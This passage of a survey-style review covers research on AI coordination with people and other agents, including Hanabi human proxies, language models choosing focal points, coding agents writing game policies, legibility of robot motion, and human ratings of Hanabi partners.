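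Fictitious co-play had done well with people in Overcooked, but here it scored 7 points less than off-belief learning. Its pool contained 144 partners, taken from four training stages of each of 36 self-play agents. Such a pool can prepare an agent for many kinds of partner without including any that use H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent, so a different run might have done somewhat better.

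### How much human data is enough?

Among the two-player agents trained on no human games beyond the released ones, the best used no human games. This is consistent with the argument about equally good conventions, because many Hanabi conventions are not arbitrary. A player can work out from the rules that a partner probably hints at a card for a reason, and the higher levels of off-belief learning work similarly.

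The released games seem to have been too few for the methods that used them. A clone trained on them predicted 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for a clone trained on the full data. The best-response agent practiced with the weaker clone, and self-play with a human penalty used it as the model of human play to stay close to. With the full data, the best-response agent scored 22.59, above off-belief learning, but it had an unusual advantage because its practice partner was trained on the same games as the proxies that tested it. Chirra and colleagues have since obtained higher scores with the proxies by using written conventions to steer self-play.

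Much less data was enough in a driving experiment by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained simulated cars that gained a point for reaching their destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. They also trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalized the cars for departing from that model during 20 billion steps of self-play. In tests among recorded human traffic, the share of journeys with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Using 30 hours of human driving brought no further improvement (0.8%). A program that relied mainly on imitation, with 52 days of data, had a rate of 1.6%.

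One likely reason for the difference is that drivers use the same few habits almost constantly, so even a short recording shows each habit many times. Hanabi conventions depend on the exact state of the game, and some states come up rarely.

Some of the improvement in driving may not come from conventions. The penalized cars drove more slowly, taking 64 steps per journey instead of 38, and left more room for others, which would prevent collisions even with drivers who had different habits. The recorded drivers could not react to the cars, so the experiment tested whether the cars fitted into human traffic but not whether people could adjust to them.

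### The proxies as stand-ins for people

The Hanabi proxies remember the moves so far in a game, so an unexpected hint from their partner can change how they interpret later ones. But their training has ended, and they carry nothing over to the next game. A person who plays several games with the same agent, as the experts did in the second test by Hu and colleagues, can learn its habits or agree to change their own. An agent that makes this easier doesn't score any higher for it on the benchmark.

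The proxies also represent a single community, which writes down its conventions and teaches them. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that H-group conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill. That allows for some variety, but only among people who learned from the same source. Fukushima and Puphal, who analysed the released two-player games and a separate sample from the same website, say their results describe taught play rather than typical human play.

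The proxies learned from games that were better than average even for that website. The two-player games in their training data averaged 23.09 points, compared with 18.52 in Fukushima and Puphal's separate sample, which included players of all skill levels. The unfiltered Board Game Arena games that Hu and colleagues used averaged 15.88. None of the proxies' training games scored zero, so the proxies apparently never learned from a lost game.

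An agent's score depends considerably on which human model it plays with. Level-4 off-belief agents scored over 4 points higher with these proxies than with Clone Bot, the earlier model built from Board Game Arena games. Clone Bot is a somewhat weaker player, which may explain part of the gap, but the two models also learned from different communities. A high score on the benchmark is therefore good evidence that an agent can work with skilled H-group players, and weaker evidence that it can work with anyone else. Dizdarević and colleagues accept that the proxies still need to be tested directly, by having people play with them and compare the experience with playing with other people.

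## Language models and conventions stated in words

An agent can find out which convention people use from recorded games or from language. The names of the options can make one of them stand out to players who share the relevant background, and if people have written a convention down, designers can give the agent the text. Most of the agents described so far could use neither names nor text, because they learned from rewards and saw the options only as numbers.

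### Labels as focal points

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models find focal points as people do. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick any answer, guess another person's answer, or try to match a partner. The main measure was the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, scaled by the number of options.

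When the task was just to pick, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but this advantage shrank when the task was to match. The models still did no worse than people on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models favoured options in the middle and people used a wider range of cues. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

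Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement with each other to the human level or above. However, the measure only compares players within a group, so models can agree on an answer that few people would choose.

Labels can also carry meaning that a stranger can work out. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player shows a card from their hand to tell a partner which of the partner's cards is the target. Sometimes the best clue has nothing in common with the target, and the partner has to reason that any other target would have called for a different clue. In three of the four kinds of situation, four language models always gave the clue that people would give, and in the hardest kind they did so 94% of the time.

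### Incompatible signals in simple games

The same researchers got much worse results in most of their main tests, nine small games that each isolate one coordination problem. In some tests, a model read a description of the game and chose each move. In others, it wrote code for both players before the game began. The researchers instructed the models to prepare for independently developed partners.

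In Cat and Dog, removing the wall guarantees 5 points, but models choosing their own moves mostly averaged less than 5 when paired with other models. As in the failed game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 described earlier, they tended to settle on a light signal and call it "natural", even when they had just noted that it was arbitrary. Gemini always used "on" for a cat, so it did well when paired with itself.

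Hayler and colleagues also asked each model for its move 100 times from the same position. Some, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they did not guess from the light alone.

Coded policies had the same problem. On average, they scored 9.75 with the partner they were written for, 2.41 with a policy from another run of the same model and −0.51 with a policy from a different model. Many models tried to choose a code by order, pairing the first animal with the first state of the light. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, but some models put "on" first, while others put "off" first by treating "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. The approach would also fail between languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes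 before *Katze* (cat).

The models' choices changed with the wording even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light, and Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point when the description was in German. GPT-5.2 was less careful when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal.

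Alphabetical order did help in another of the games, Tiny Hanabi. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which one to the partner by playing A or C, for up to 10 points, or can play B for a safe 8. In one version, using A for card 1 and C for card 2 is as good as using the opposite signals, and nearly all the coded policies used A for 1 and C for 2. They averaged 9.53 points with policies from other models, more than a method that ignores labels could safely earn. In the original version, the opposite signals pay more. Some policies followed the alphabet and others followed the payoffs, and the average between models fell to 6.48.

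### A shared text of principles

Zero-shot coordination lets designers agree on a general method in advance. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose agreeing on a short text of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their own version, the model must avoid any policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. It does this by checking whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two similar players could swap roles.

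With this text, the models that chose their own moves consistently removed the wall and scored 5 with each other. The table shows the text's effect on coded policies in four games. Each cell gives the average score with the intended partner, then with policies from other models. In the ten-round game, Alice and Bob can work out a signal as they play, or reveal the answer every time for a safe total of 50. In the tunnel, two agents have to pass each other at a narrow spot and lose a point for every step.

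| Game | Without the principles | With the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 / −0.51 | 5.50 / 4.46 |
| Ten-round signalling | 96.33 / 25.49 | 63.12 / 36.23 |
| Tiny Hanabi, equal codes | 9.87 / 9.53 | 8.80 / 7.10 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.47 / −21.83 | −8.49 / −15.96 |

The gain with other models is clear only in Cat and Dog. In the ten-round game and the tunnel, it is small compared with the uncertainty. In Tiny Hanabi, the principles hurt performance by steering models away from a code that almost all of them would otherwise have chosen.

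The principles can also make a model too cautious to learn from its partner. When Grok 4.1 Fast played the ten-round game with a copy of itself, choosing each move, it averaged 95.80 without the principles and exactly 50 with them. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution better than relying on a brittle convention. That is reasonable for a single round with a stranger, but over ten rounds a pair has time to recover from a few early mistakes.

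Hayler and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the principles and keep versions that helped separately written policies work together in two of the games. The resulting text is about a third as long as the original and tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations. With this text, Grok 4.1 Fast improved further when it chose its own moves, and coded policies from different models worked together modestly better.

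### Coding agents that revise their policies

Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Each agent received the rules of a game and had two hours to write a policy. Its goal was to maximize the score with independently written partners, but it could test drafts only in self-play, where a draft plays with copies of itself. It was told to treat self-play only as a check that the policy was competent. At the end, it kept the version it predicted would score best with independently written partners. The finished policy then played without help from the language model.

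The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no contact between runs. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the OvercookedV2 kitchens. The first column of scores gives the highest average score when paired with other runs among the four methods Gessler and colleagues tested. The other cells give the self-play score, then the average score when paired with other runs.

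| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 6 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

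Policies from different models also worked well together, and those from the two strongest models did best. Weaker models had more trouble coordinating. In Test-Time Simple, GPT-5.5 averaged 127 in self-play but 33 when paired with policies from its other runs.

The Test-Time kitchens are the most informative, because cooks there must develop a signal during play. In one of GPT-6 Astra's policies, the cook who knows the recipe places a marker and watches which ingredient the other cook adds. This cook reuses markers that led to the right dish and tries a different one if the other cook does nothing. The other cook also learns, treating a change of marker after cooking has begun as a correction.

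Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners, including slow ones and ones that read signals differently, to find misunderstandings that self-play would not reveal. After some of these partners misread its signal, it added a rule to switch to another signal when the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in.

The coding agents also did well in Yokai, in which two players look at face-down cards and move them until each colour forms one connected group. In the version with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 when paired with other runs and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. With imperfect memory, the two models averaged 6.5 and 6.9, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a sample of 25 games.

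### Why the results differ

Hayler and colleagues found that language models coordinate badly even in tiny games. Chirra and colleagues tested newer models in different, more complicated games, let them revise their policies, and found that they coordinated well.

Chirra and colleagues separated the first two factors by also asking for a policy in a single step, as the earlier study had. Across three models and ten games, repeated revision gave a higher average with other runs than single-step writing in 25 of 30 comparisons. In Demo Cook Simple, revision raised GPT-6 Astra's average with other runs from 151 to 191, while in Test-Time Wide the single-step policies did slightly better. But much of the improvement came from the model itself, since GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier learning method in nine of the ten games even when it wrote its policy in one step.

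Newer models do not always choose more safely, though. Hayler and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Sol chose its own moves in Cat and Dog, it removed the wall only 11% of the time even at high reasoning effort, much less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning raised the rate for Claude Opus 5 from zero to 74%, but lowered the scores of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote policies in one step for Grounded Coordination Simple, where a cook can likewise give up points to reveal the hidden information. Those policies averaged 130 both in self-play and when paired with policies from other runs.

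So the game, or the task of writing a policy instead of choosing a move, probably matters too. A cook can watch a partner and correct a misunderstanding, whereas Cat and Dog ends with Bob's guess. Repeated play alone is not enough, since the older models' coded policies also did badly together in the ten-round game. Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on Cat and Dog, which would have made the comparison more direct.

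### Giving an agent the convention

Those agents had to coordinate without an agreed convention. Hanabi players often do have one, and they can describe it to a new partner. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used such a description to steer self-play. A language model reads an instruction and a short account of what has just happened, and judges which actions fit. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

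Q(h, a) + λ log p(a | instruction, h),

where Q(h, a) is the expected score for action a after history h, and p is the probability that the language model gives to a. Like the penalty for departing from human play, the second term mainly decides between actions of similar value.

They first tried this in a game where Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point and which lose one. She says a number, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob takes a ball, it becomes a losing one. With ordinary learning, the agents found codes that worked perfectly but made no sense to an outsider. With the instruction that Bob should select the number his partner says, all ten training runs reached the same intuitive policy, in which Bob took the ball Alice named and ended the game when she repeated a number. The instruction did not mention ending the game, so the agents had to learn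 that from the rewards.

In Hanabi, agents instructed to play cards after a colour hint averaged 23.78 in self-play, and agents instructed to play cards after a rank hint averaged 23.92. Agents without an instruction averaged 23.96. Choosing a convention that people could describe in a sentence or two therefore lowered the self-play score very little.

Hu and Sadigh then asked ten people to play one game with each of three agents: an ordinary agent, one that followed the colour instruction, and one that followed the rank instruction. Each person read the instruction for only one of the last two, and the researchers varied which one.

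| Agent | Average with people | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, person not told | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, person told | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Following a simple convention did not help when the person did not know about it. With so few games, the averages are uncertain by 2 to 3 points, but the benefit of reading the instruction is still clear. The study did not test whether describing the ordinary agent's habits would also have helped people. That agent's mixture of colour and rank hints would have been harder to describe.

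### Written conventions and coding agents

H-group conventions are much more detailed than those instructions. At Level 1, the beginners' level, a hint usually means the partner should play one particular card, called the focus. If the hint touches the card the partner would discard next, that card is the focus, and the hint may mean the partner should keep it instead. Other rules cover hints that mean an earlier card should be played first.

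A language model can apply such rules during play, but DeepSeek-R1 did this poorly in the benchmark of Dizdarević and colleagues, averaging under 10 points in two-player games even with a description of the conventions. Chirra and colleagues instead had their coding agents turn the Level 1 text into policies. They tested the policies with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows the same conventions and averages 21.05 points when paired with itself. The last column of the table gives scores with the human proxies from the benchmark.

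| Agent | With other runs | With the H-group bot | With human proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Self-play with large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, unaided | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Self-play pulled towards coded policy | 24.14 | 21.97 | 21.75 |

Off-belief agents were almost perfectly compatible with each other but scored only about 5 points with the bot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored much higher with the bot even without the written conventions, and giving it the conventions added more than 5 points. One of its policies written without them treated a hinted card as probably playable, gave this assumption less weight after one such card failed, and dropped it after two failures.

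The text did not help Claude Fable 5.1 play with the human proxies. It scored about a point lower with the text than without it, a difference within the margin of error. The proxies learned from people who may use techniques beyond Level 1, so knowing the beginners' rules may not be enough to predict the proxies' moves.

In three-player games, written conventions also led coding agents to use the finesse. GPT-6 Astra's policies started 43% of the simple finesses available to them and completed 32%. Without the written conventions, they started fewer than 1% and completed none.

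Written conventions help only if the model is capable enough to use them. Giving the conventions to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its average self-play score from 13.82 to 1.54 and did not improve its score with the bot. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored lower in self-play with the conventions, but its average with the bot rose from 6.02 to 12.79.

### Improving play within a convention

The coded policies followed the conventions well but were weaker Hanabi players than the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game reveals. A network can learn this over billions of moves, but self-play gives it no way to read a written convention. They combined the two by training a network to minimize

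L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ L_CE(θ), where L_CE(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a_code | τ)].

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and L_SP is the self-play loss, which falls as the score rises. For each history τ that occurs in play, a_code is the action the coded policy would take, and π_θ(a_code | τ) is the probability that the network takes the same action. The second term is a penalty that grows as this probability falls. With λ = 0.2, the network can still take a different action where doing so raises the score enough.

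The method resembles self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, but it uses a program written from a text instead of the clone, so it needs no recorded games. The network was trained with the same large entropy bonus as the second agent in the table. Adding the pull towards GPT-6 Astra's code raised its average score with the bot from 4.41 to 21.97 and with the human proxies from 11.64 to 21.75, while its self-play score fell slightly, from 24.48 to 24.28. At least among these agents, it was possible to score very well with a copy and still score well with an H-group partner.

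The network also scored higher with the bot than the bot did with a copy of itself. This is possible because a convention settles what a hint means but leaves other decisions open, such as which useful hint to give first, when to take a risk and which card is safe to discard. The network could improve these decisions while keeping the meanings that the bot relied on.

With three players, the network scored slightly higher than the coded policy (22.91 against 22.72), but with five it scored lower (20.03 against 20.91).

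### What the agent tries to maximize

Chirra and colleagues also tested how much the coding agents' compatibility depended on their instructions. In the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, they told some agents to maximize the score with unknown partners and others to maximize only the self-play score, keeping the models, tools and time limit the same. In the self-play condition, the researchers automatically kept the policy with the highest self-play score.

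When the goal was self-play, more capable models scored higher with their own copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with other runs also grew. They were better at finding specialized conventions that only a copy would know. When the goal was to work with unknown partners, more capable models scored higher with other runs. Greater ability therefore made the policies better at the instructed goal, but did not by itself make them compatible.

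The weaker models' self-play policies scored higher with their own copies than the stronger models' cooperative policies did with policies from other runs. So the weaker models could write competent policies, and their difficulty was at least partly in writing policies that worked with unfamiliar partners.

### Prior knowledge and human partners

Language models' training data may include descriptions of these games, so separate runs might agree because they reproduce the same memorized solution. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking the models about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts or describe their coordination problems, yet its policies beat all the earlier methods. The Claude models named all six, but no model could reconstruct a layout exactly.

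The researchers also designed two new kitchens, so remembered solutions cannot explain the results in them. In one, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 76 in self-play and 64 when paired with other runs, while ordinary self-play networks averaged 90 and 31. In the other, the model averaged 80 and 75, and the networks averaged 80 and 36.

In Hanabi, prior knowledge probably matters more. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about Level 1 conventions, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples. An agent without the text therefore still knew something about the conventions, which may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.1 did so much better with the bot than off-belief learning did.

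More general shared knowledge is harder to rule out, but it is not necessarily a flaw, because people also rely on common ideas about what an action means when they work with strangers. But models that learned from similar text may share habits that people lack, such as the preference for middle options that Aharon and colleagues found. All the partners in the coding-agent experiments were programs, including the proxies trained on human games. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings. Hu and Sadigh tested their agents with only ten people, and the agents did well only when the person had also read the convention.

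## What people want in a partner besides a good score

Most of the experiments so far judge a partner by the score. But a person playing with an agent also has to work out what it is doing, and may stop trying if that is too hard. Human proxies never get frustrated, so tests with them cannot show whether a person would give up. Some researchers have therefore asked people to rate their partners, and found that a high score does not guarantee a high rating.

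### Predictability and legibility

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two easily confused qualities of robot motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out from the motion.

The two can conflict. Suppose a robot arm may reach for either of two bottles standing side by side, and an observer considers both equally likely. The observer expects the arm to start straight ahead 80% of the time, whichever bottle is the target. If the target is the left bottle, the observer expects a swing to the left 18% of the time and a swing to the right 2% of the time, and the reverse for the right bottle. Starting straight ahead is the most predictable motion, but it reveals nothing about the target. After a swing to the left,

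P(left bottle | swing left) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.9.

The less predictable motion is therefore more legible. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two qualities can pull in opposite directions.

Exaggerated motion helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, programmed a robot to depart from the expected path to make its goal clearer, but limited how far it could go. People understood the robot's intention better when it stayed within the limit, but larger departures confused them and made them less confident about the goal. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested such motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort.

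In Hanabi, players who share a convention can know which hint to expect in a given situation and infer the purpose of the hint they receive.

### SmartBot against other-play

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents as partners for people. One was SmartBot, the hand-written program that had crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents. The other had trained with other-play, which discourages arbitrary choices, and with the card-prediction task. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its training prepared it for unfamiliar partners.

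Each of 29 people played a practice game, then three games with each agent. They did not know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. After every game, people rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.709), though with only 87 games per agent and decks of varying difficulty, the test could have missed a real difference. But in the final comparison, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted more and understood more, and which they thought was the better player. Opinion was split on the eighth question, about mental workload.

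Some people strongly preferred the partner they scored worse with. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, one of them twice. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 points with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the most extreme answer available in favour of SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated their Hanabi experience at 6 or 7 out of 7 gave the other-play agent much lower ratings for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other ten players did. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally.

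One likely reason is that SmartBot follows some common human conventions. Experienced players know what a hint usually means and expect their partner to act on it. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is harder with a partner whose moves they cannot interpret. One participant complained about the other-play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

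The scores only weakly support this explanation. More experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot (r = 0.25) but not with the other-play agent (r = 0.19). Those correlations are too similar to show that experience helped with one agent and not the other.

The split over workload is also easy to misread, since low effort can mean that cooperation has broken down. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up trying to coordinate with it.

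People also had only three games to learn an agent's habits. Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, so people were still learning about either the game or their partners. Hanabi players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss their games afterwards, which this experiment did not allow. In Hu and Sadigh's small test, people did much better with an agent after reading a description of its convention.

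### A larger study with eight agents

In 2025, Siu and colleagues looked for features of an agent's play that predict how people will rate it. Each of their 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, with the first game in each set as practice. Participants received a dollar for every point they averaged, so they had a reason to care about the score.

After playing with each agent, people answered six questions about teamwork, trust, mutual understanding, predictability and future performance. The researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. They also measured how each agent played with other programs. The table shows some of these measurements, and its last column gives the percentage of turns on which the agent discarded a card it knew was playable.

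| Agent | Score with own copy | Score with other methods | Variety of moves | Known playable cards discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.27 | 12.54 | 2.76 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.43 | 14.82 | 2.82 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.17 | 13.54 | 2.80 | 0.0% |
| Other-play | 23.90 | 16.40 | 2.74 | 0.1% |
| Any-Play | 23.13 | 16.13 | 2.65 | 0.2% |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | 10.39 | 2.73 | 0.4% |
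| HolmesBot | 20.68 | 6.20 | 2.56 | 0.5% |
| Random moves | 1.18 | 1.64 | 2.91 | 4.1% |

The off-belief agents, which start from the literal content of hints, received some of the highest teamwork ratings and scored higher with people than the other-play and Any-Play agents did. A learned agent can therefore be a popular partner even if it was trained without human data. The study did not include agents trained on human games, because their creators had not released them.

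SmartBot and the other-play agent received similar ratings in the larger study. Siu and colleagues describe this as consistent with their earlier study, but in that study the scores were similar and the ratings clearly favoured SmartBot. The difference may come from the players' experience. About two thirds of the players in the earlier study were experienced, and they disliked the other-play agent, while the less experienced players rated the two agents about equally. In the larger study, only 93 of the 241 people rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher. Comparing the ratings of experienced and inexperienced players in the larger study would test this explanation.

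### How much the score mattered

The next table shows how strongly several measurements correlated with the teamwork rating. It excludes the agent that moved at random, because an extreme case can dominate a correlation.

| Measurement | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Score with own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with agents from the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with agents from other methods | 0.05 (not significant) |
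| Variety of moves | 0.30 |
| Discarding cards known to be playable | −0.20 |
| Playing cards known to be playable | 0.17 |
| Playing cards known to be unplayable | 0.06 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. With the random agent included, the correlation rises to 0.35, or about 12% of the variation. People disliked the random agent, but among competent agents the score only weakly predicted how a particular person would rate a particular partner.

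Performance may matter more to people than the correlation between their individual scores and ratings suggests. The small sample of three games, the luck of the deck, and differences in how people use rating scales all weaken that correlation. On average, the off-belief agents had both higher scores and higher ratings than the other-play and Any-Play agents.

Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent's scores with other programs could predict people's ratings of it better than its scores with people do, but the evidence is thin. The correlation with ratings is 0.23 for scores with other programs, only slightly higher than the 0.20 for scores with people, and the 0.23 excludes the rule-based agents. It also uses each agent's average over many games, which removes most of the luck, while the correlation for scores with people does not.

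The table is also limited because its many ratings cover only seven agents besides the random one, and three of those seven came from off-belief learning. Any feature these three share will correlate with high ratings, whether or not people care about it. Siu and colleagues found that their measurements were too closely related to separate the effects of each one.

### Obvious mistakes

Among the agents that did not move at random, each additional percentage point of turns spent discarding a card known to be playable was associated with a teamwork rating 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale. None of these agents made this mistake on more than 0.5% of turns, so the 9-point drop is an extrapolation. Over the observed range, the fitted line falls by only about 4.5 points. Including the random agent reduces the slope to about 2.5 points per percentage point.

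The two agents that made the mistake most often, HolmesBot and SmartBot, were both rule-based. Their ratings may also reflect other features of their play.

As a more direct test, people could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, the agent had thrown away a card it knew was playable. In 43% of the presses that followed a play, the agent had played a card it knew was unplayable. These proportions are high given that such moves were very rare in games between programs, so people seem to notice and object to them.

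Even so, most of the moves that people questioned were not mistakes of these two kinds. Some may have been clashes of convention. For example, a person might hint at a card to get it played, and the agent might discard it because the hint did not prove that it was playable. The discard is not a mistake given the hint's literal information, but to the person, the agent has ignored a clear request. The study did not record what people expected in each case, so the number of such clashes is unknown.

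### Varied play can still be predictable

The positive correlation with varied play seems to suggest that people like unpredictable partners. But the measurement does not capture predictability. In a two-player game, an agent has 20 kinds of move: it can play or discard any of five cards, or name any of five colours or five ranks. The researchers calculated the entropy of each agent's moves,

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

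where p(a) is the share of the agent's moves that are of kind a. With 20 kinds of move, the highest possible value is about 3.00.

This calculation ignores the situation in which the agent makes each move. An agent can use all 20 moves equally often and still be completely predictable, if each situation always leads to the same move. An agent that nearly always discards can be unpredictable if nobody can tell when it will do something else. Predictability depends on how much uncertainty remains once an observer knows the situation:

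H(action | situation).

Another result supports this distinction. Siu and colleagues found that agents whose moves depended more on the state of the game received higher ratings (a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude). A good Hanabi player needs many kinds of moves because different situations call for different ones. The random agent had the most varied moves, but people rated it lowest.

The researchers also measured how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. Ratings were highest at intermediate values. Too little connection suggests that the players are ignoring each other, while Siu and colleagues suspect that too much leaves little room for plans that take several turns. With so few agents, though, this pattern could easily depend on one or two of them.

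### Working with other programs is a poor guide

Before this study, Lucas and Allen (2022) had proposed in *Any-Play* relying more on inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents trained by different methods. They asked whether these scores would predict human preferences better than scores from pairing agents trained by the same method.

Their own method trains two agents together. At the start of each game, one agent receives a random number z, and the other must infer it from how its partner plays. Both agents maximize

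game reward + λ log q(z | o),

where q(z | o) is the probability that the second agent gives to the correct number after observing o. The extra term encourages the first agent to develop a recognizable style for each number, so the second agent gets practice with many styles. Only the second agent takes part in the tests.

Lucas and Allen tested 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods, with 2,500 games for each pairing. Any-Play with the prediction task added averaged the highest score when paired with agents from other methods, at 14.2. Other-play with the same task averaged 13.1, no better than the same agents without other-play. Off-belief agents averaged 24.2 with agents from their own method but 5.2 with the rest, the lowest score of all.

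In the larger study by Siu and colleagues, other-play and Any-Play had the highest scores when paired with other methods, but people gave them low teamwork ratings. The off-belief agents were among the most popular, and they also scored higher with people than those two did.

An average across other methods depends on which methods are in the pool. Of the 104 existing agents that Lucas and Allen collected, 74 used the Simplified Action Decoder and only five used off-belief learning. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool could produce a different correlation with ratings. A pool of programs that play like people would probably be more informative. With the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, for example, off-belief learning did outperform other-play.

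### Rating a human and two programs

Neither study by Siu and colleagues included a human partner for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked 94 students to play two Hanabi games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and a learned agent trained only with the rule-based one.

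The students then completed two questionnaires, answering on a scale from 1 to 6. One measured how cooperative the partner seemed, including whether it "made clear what it wanted to achieve", was predictable and responded to guidance. The other measured the sense of being a team, with separate questions about the team, the partner's contribution and the student's own contribution.

| Average rating | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
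|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The difference in perceived cooperativity between the rule-based agent and a human partner was surprisingly small (d = 0.23). On the question closest to predictability, both averaged 3.7, while the learned agent averaged 2.3. These results fit the idea that people are comfortable with a program whose habits resemble human ones.

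The result is not a fair test of learned agents in general. Agents trained with a single partner typically do badly with anyone else, so this one probably played poorly with the students. Attig and colleagues did not link the ratings to game scores, so the ratings may reflect bad results as much as unclear intentions. Before filling in the questionnaires, the students also learned whether each partner was a person or a program, which may have favoured the human.

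Students rated their own contribution about the same regardless of partner. Those who considered the learned agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher when playing with it. People may blame their partner when coordination fails, even though a misunderstanding in Hanabi depends on how both players use and interpret hints.

### What ratings can measure

Ratings can reveal problems that don't show up in the score of a short experiment. A person who has stopped trusting an agent may stop giving it useful hints, as some players did with the other-play agent. Over many games, this would probably lower the score too. Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on games between people are unlikely to learn how a loss of trust changes a partner's play.

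But liking a partner is different from coordinating well with it. In the experiment with the two bottles, the robot that always followed people's choices had the highest trust ratings, although it left nearly everyone at the worse goal. Training agents only to get high ratings might produce agents that defer when they should lead.

Questionnaires also can't show whether people actually understand an agent, only whether they feel they do. Researchers could test predictability directly by pausing the game and asking people what the agent will do next, and legibility by asking what its last hint was meant to achieve. They could then check the answers against the agent's policy. None of the three Hanabi studies did this, so their results don't show whether the popular agents were easier to predict or only felt easier to play with.

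### When an improvement breaks expectations

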